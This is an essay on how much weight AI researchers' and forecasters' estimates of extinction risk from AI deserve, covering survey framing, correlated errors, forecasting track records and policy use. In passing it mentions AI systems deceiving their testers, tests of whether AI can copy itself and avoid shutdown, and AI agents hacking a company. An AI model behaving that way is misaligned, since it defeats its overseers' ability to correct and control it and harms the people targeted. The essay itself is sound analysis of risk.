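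A 5% estimate also may not be an admission, because an outsider can't tell whether it understates or overstates what the researcher privately believes. She might believe 30% and be playing the danger down, or believe 0.1% and be playing it up because everybody around her says 10%. Almost half of the researchers in the 2024 round gave less than 10%, so quoting only the more worried ones gives a skewed picture of the survey.

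The third premise is the weakest. The legal rule is about whether the speaker believes what he says, and a man who admits that he owes his brother $5,000 almost certainly knows whether he does. An AI researcher who admits to a 10% chance of extinction may be just as honest and have no way of knowing whether that figure is right. The argument is therefore a good answer to people who think researchers are insincere, but it gives little reason to think that their number is correct.

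### What one answer is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% probability that the danger is serious, meaning that AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless people do much more to prevent it. She then learns that a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. If S stands for "the danger is serious" and R for the researcher's report:

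P(S|R) = P(R|S)P(S) / [P(R|S)P(S) + P(R|¬S)P(¬S)]

The outsider has to guess how often researchers would give such a figure in each case. If the danger is serious, they are more likely to have run into signs of it, such as systems that deceive their testers or safety methods that keep failing. Suppose 60% would then say 5% or more. If the danger isn't serious, some would still say so, because a speculative argument convinced them or because 5% is what they write when they mean "unlikely". Suppose 30% would. The result is:

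(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Different incentives change the two guesses. The last two columns of this table give the outsider's new probability that the danger is serious, after she hears a figure of 5% or more and after she hears a lower one:

| Researcher's situation | Says 5% or more if danger is serious | Says 5% or more if it isn't | After a high figure | After a low figure |
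|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special pressure | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Strong pressure to deny danger | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Incentive to exaggerate | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |

The 40% reflects the admission-against-interest argument. That row assumes pressure silences half of the researchers who would have raised a true alarm but five-sixths of those who would have raised a false one. This makes sense if people want good evidence before they risk their careers. But some people speak out because they are brave or have savings, which doesn't make them better informed. If pressure silenced half of both groups, the figures for true and false alarms would be 30% and 15%, and the outsider's estimate would return to 18%.

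The last column matters for the comparison with other fields because it shows that a low figure should reassure an outsider very little when insiders are under strong pressure to deny danger. The outsider's estimate falls only from 10% to 8%. Someone who knew before 1986 how much NASA's managers wanted a low number could have discounted their figure of 1 in 100,000 in this way.

For ESPAI's anonymous respondents, something between 12% and 18% seems about right. The 40% figure would suit an engineer whose employer punishes dissent. These are all probabilities that the danger is serious, not that it will end in catastrophe. If the outsider thinks a serious danger ends in catastrophe half the time and a lesser one never does, moving from 10% to 18% raises her estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 9%. If her original 10% came from news stories about worried researchers, it already reflects some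 of this evidence, and she has to avoid counting it twice.

### A thousand answers aren't a thousand witnesses

With guesses of 60% and 30%, one high answer doubles the odds that the danger is serious, from 1:9 to 2:9. If every further high answer doubled them again, ten would bring the outsider to 99%, and a thousand would make her practically certain. It would be absurd to become certain about the future of humanity because a thousand people gave an answer of 5% or more.

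The doubling would be justified only if the answers were independent, meaning that one researcher's mistake didn't make another's more likely. But AI researchers read the same papers and listen to the same colleagues. The organisers' briefing on AI for the 2022 forecasting tournament listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

Statisticians have a rough formula for how much shared error reduces the value of a sample. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

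n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in researchers' estimates have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a thousand estimates is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about as accurate as averaging two. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers. A large survey is still useful for measuring accurately what the field believes, but it can't show whether the field is right.

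Language models are an extreme case. In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, published *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question five times each, and the median answer was 10.0%. If the models were independent experts, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.6 percentage points, half the margin for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. That smaller margin is not evidence that the models' estimate is more accurate than the researchers'.

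Kauk doesn't believe that, and calls the answers "not independent judgments". The models learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, but their average was no higher, and closer agreement of this kind adds no evidence. A researcher who consults a chatbot before filling in the next survey may be reading a repetition of her colleagues' earlier answers.

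Two of his results are harder to explain as copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, and models that reasoned for longer gave much the same best guess but a higher upper limit. However, price only roughly tracks capability, and a more capable model may have absorbed more of what worried people have written.

In 2023, the middle 90% of human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which makes it less likely that they were all copying from one source.

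### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 912 college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In the follow-up that AI Impacts discusses, the institute asked people from the same sample for odds, after showing them ten examples that included a coin toss, death by lightning and a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These medians are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than those given as percentages.

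No new fact about AI or asteroids explains a drop like that. Many people probably start with a judgment in words, such as "possible but very unlikely", and then look for a number that sounds right, which might be 2% on a percentage scale but one in several million beside examples about lightning and presidents.

The lower number isn't a reliable measure of what the public really thinks. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament put extinction from causes outside human control at about 1 in 25,000. The public's figure of 1 in 15 million is 600 times lower, even though it covers every cause. The examples may have made people's answers too low, just as the percentage scale may have made them too high. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

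Nobody knows how much the percentage format raises AI researchers' answers. One of the institute's employees guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That sounds right, but a typical ESPAI respondent has spent much less time on the question than a tournament expert. The effect is also so large that it would matter even if it were much weaker among researchers. If the format raised their answers only tenfold, their latest figure of 10% would correspond to 1% without it.

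AI Impacts replied that people would round a tiny estimate to 0% or 1%. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, did find that 7 of 163 people in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. But the reply assumes that respondents have a definite guess to round before they see the question, and they may instead make one up on the spot. AI Impacts could easily settle this by asking a random half of its next respondents for odds, without any examples.

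The setting probably affects estimates too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% for the risk from "unimpeded" AI development. The 89 respondents had chosen to attend a talk and discussion about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave these estimates just afterward, so an outsider can infer little about AI from the number.

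Even a careful organisation can misdescribe what its experts were estimating. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress was closest to reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and changed the wording after readers complained, according to a discussion beneath its *Introducing LEAP*. The share of experts who will choose a scenario is different from the probability that it happens. An expert would answer 23% if she were certain that progress would be slow but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and also if she saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel would agree about it.

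### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, and all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of a species building something more intelligent than itself. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how often large ones should occur, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests everywhere. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings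 dressed up as numbers". Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a forecaster has earned trust through her record on other questions, that record can't show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it exactly, and the second does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Suppose they predict separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better, and under another, about a trillion.

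The problem is real but smaller than those numbers suggest. If both people forecast the same events, and we compare only the ones with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts are enough. An even simpler test is to have one person forecast many unrelated disasters. If she gives each of 300 disasters a 1% chance and her estimates are accurate, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. This can show whether she exaggerates rare dangers in general, but she might still be good at forecasting floods and bank failures and bad at forecasting AI.

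Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field. And one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to choose the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to go too low, but set these aside because people use high figures to justify restrictions. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

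Policymakers don't always know how to interpret these figures either. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower.

One answer to them is that past cases exist, though they are only loosely similar. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several kinds, including species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, inventions that people once thought threatening, and faulty products. His estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them.

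Freitas-Groff's treatment of inventions shows why the range is so wide. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, one standard formula puts the chance that the next one will at 0.5/(n + 1). Someone who counts ten such inventions gets 4.5%, and someone who counts a hundred gets 0.5%. Whether to count dynamite or the printing press is a judgment call. Freitas-Groff calls his exercise rough. It gives a reason to take the risk seriously that doesn't rely on anybody's intuition about AI, but the top of its range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

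A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably make things worse, and they claim both. They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

Governments often don't need a precise number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 10%, the measure saves 82 million lives on average. If the risk is 0.01%, it still saves 82,000, at about $120,000 each. That is far less than American regulators are usually willing to spend to prevent a death, so the measure is worth buying at either figure. A ban that cost many trillions might be worth it at 10% but not at 0.01%, so a good estimate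 is crucial for that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the most drastic policies, but their objection matters much less for cheap ones.

### Does knowing the machine help?

Forecasting extinction from AI requires knowledge of much more than AI. Machine-learning researchers know most about how capable the systems may become, and something about how to control what they do. Virologists and soldiers may know more about whether a hostile system could kill everybody, and political scientists may know more about how governments would react.

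Research on whether specialists forecast better than generalists has produced mixed results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders, so expertise can evidently help with forecasts over decades on some subjects.

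In the tournament so far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall, and the experts more accurate on AI. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that if anyone's figures deserve attention, it's the superforecasters'. They cite past research that found subject experts forecast worse.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives a subtler reason to trust the superforecasters. Pessimistic people may be drawn to study catastrophes and so become the experts, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic can correct themselves when their predictions fail. But this feedback comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Someone who always predicts that no catastrophe will happen also scores well in most years, whatever the real risk.

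*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who organise forecasting tournaments, describes such tournaments as badly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find. An outsider has good reason to listen to AI researchers about what systems will be able to do in three years, but neither they nor superforecasters have a relevant track record on whether those systems will end humanity.

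### What keeps informed people apart

If the disagreement came from ignorance, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this over eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism recommended the worried experts. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants read, argued and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

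The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants said that even these small changes often had nothing to do with the discussions.

The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them accurately. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also thought it would remain very hard to kill everyone, even for an advanced AI, and had more faith in society's response.

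Most of the gap between the two groups disappeared when they gave forecasts for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. ESPAI's general question has no end date, so a respondent could share the sceptics' view of this century and still give a high figure.

The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. But no single question was expected to narrow the disagreement much. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap by 1.2 points.

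These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Readers of the institute's summary argued about which habit is better. One pointed out that anybody who predicts a break with the past has to give an argument, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people in AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

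It isn't clear which side's argument depends on more steps. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group's own summary was that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If disaster requires five steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 33%. If survival requires five such steps, the probability of disaster is about 67%. Two people can therefore be equally confident about every step and still disagree about the risk, because they assume different default outcomes.

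Learning that their own peers had changed their minds would have moved both groups a good deal. Following peers may be sensible, since they notice things, but it can also keep a whole group wrong. In the larger tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one. They may have felt freer to make forecasts that nobody could soon prove wrong, or they may have thought that AI wouldn't become dangerous for some time.

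The institute picked the 22 people because they disagreed, so they don't represent any wider group. They gave their answers more than three years before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026. The sceptics had said real demonstrations of harmful behaviour would sway them more than theory, so it would be worth asking them again.

### What the figures can support

An outsider can infer a rough order of magnitude from researchers' figures, if the percentage format hasn't inflated them too badly, but can't use them to tell a 3% risk from a 10% one. Still, the typical AI researcher evidently doesn't regard a catastrophe as a one-in-a-million event, and neither did the sceptics. If an existential catastrophe killed everybody, the sceptics' 0.12% would amount to about 10 million expected deaths, and many of the sceptics called their own figures worryingly high.

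Comparisons between risks are more reliable than the figures themselves, because a person who exaggerates one small probability has probably exaggerated the others too. The tournament's superforecasters and experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed about eightfold. Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion from scratch, the superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought that AI was more neglected, but not necessarily that it deserved the most money overall.

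The figures are also a good reason to investigate. A doctor who sees a 5% chance that a lump is cancer orders a biopsy rather than chemotherapy. For AI, the equivalent would be more testing of systems for dangerous abilities, more research on how to control them, and better forecasting. These are worth funding even if the true risk turns out to be far below 5%.

A government can't work out from these figures which policy to choose. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Similarly, a researcher who says 10% has already allowed for the precautions she expects people to take. A government needs to know how much a particular precaution would change the risk. A law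 that cut it from 10% to 9.9% would achieve less than one that cut it from 1% to 0.5%. The judgements of the 272 experts who considered AI's risks both with and without pragmatic mitigations are closer to what a government needs than any single p(doom) can be.
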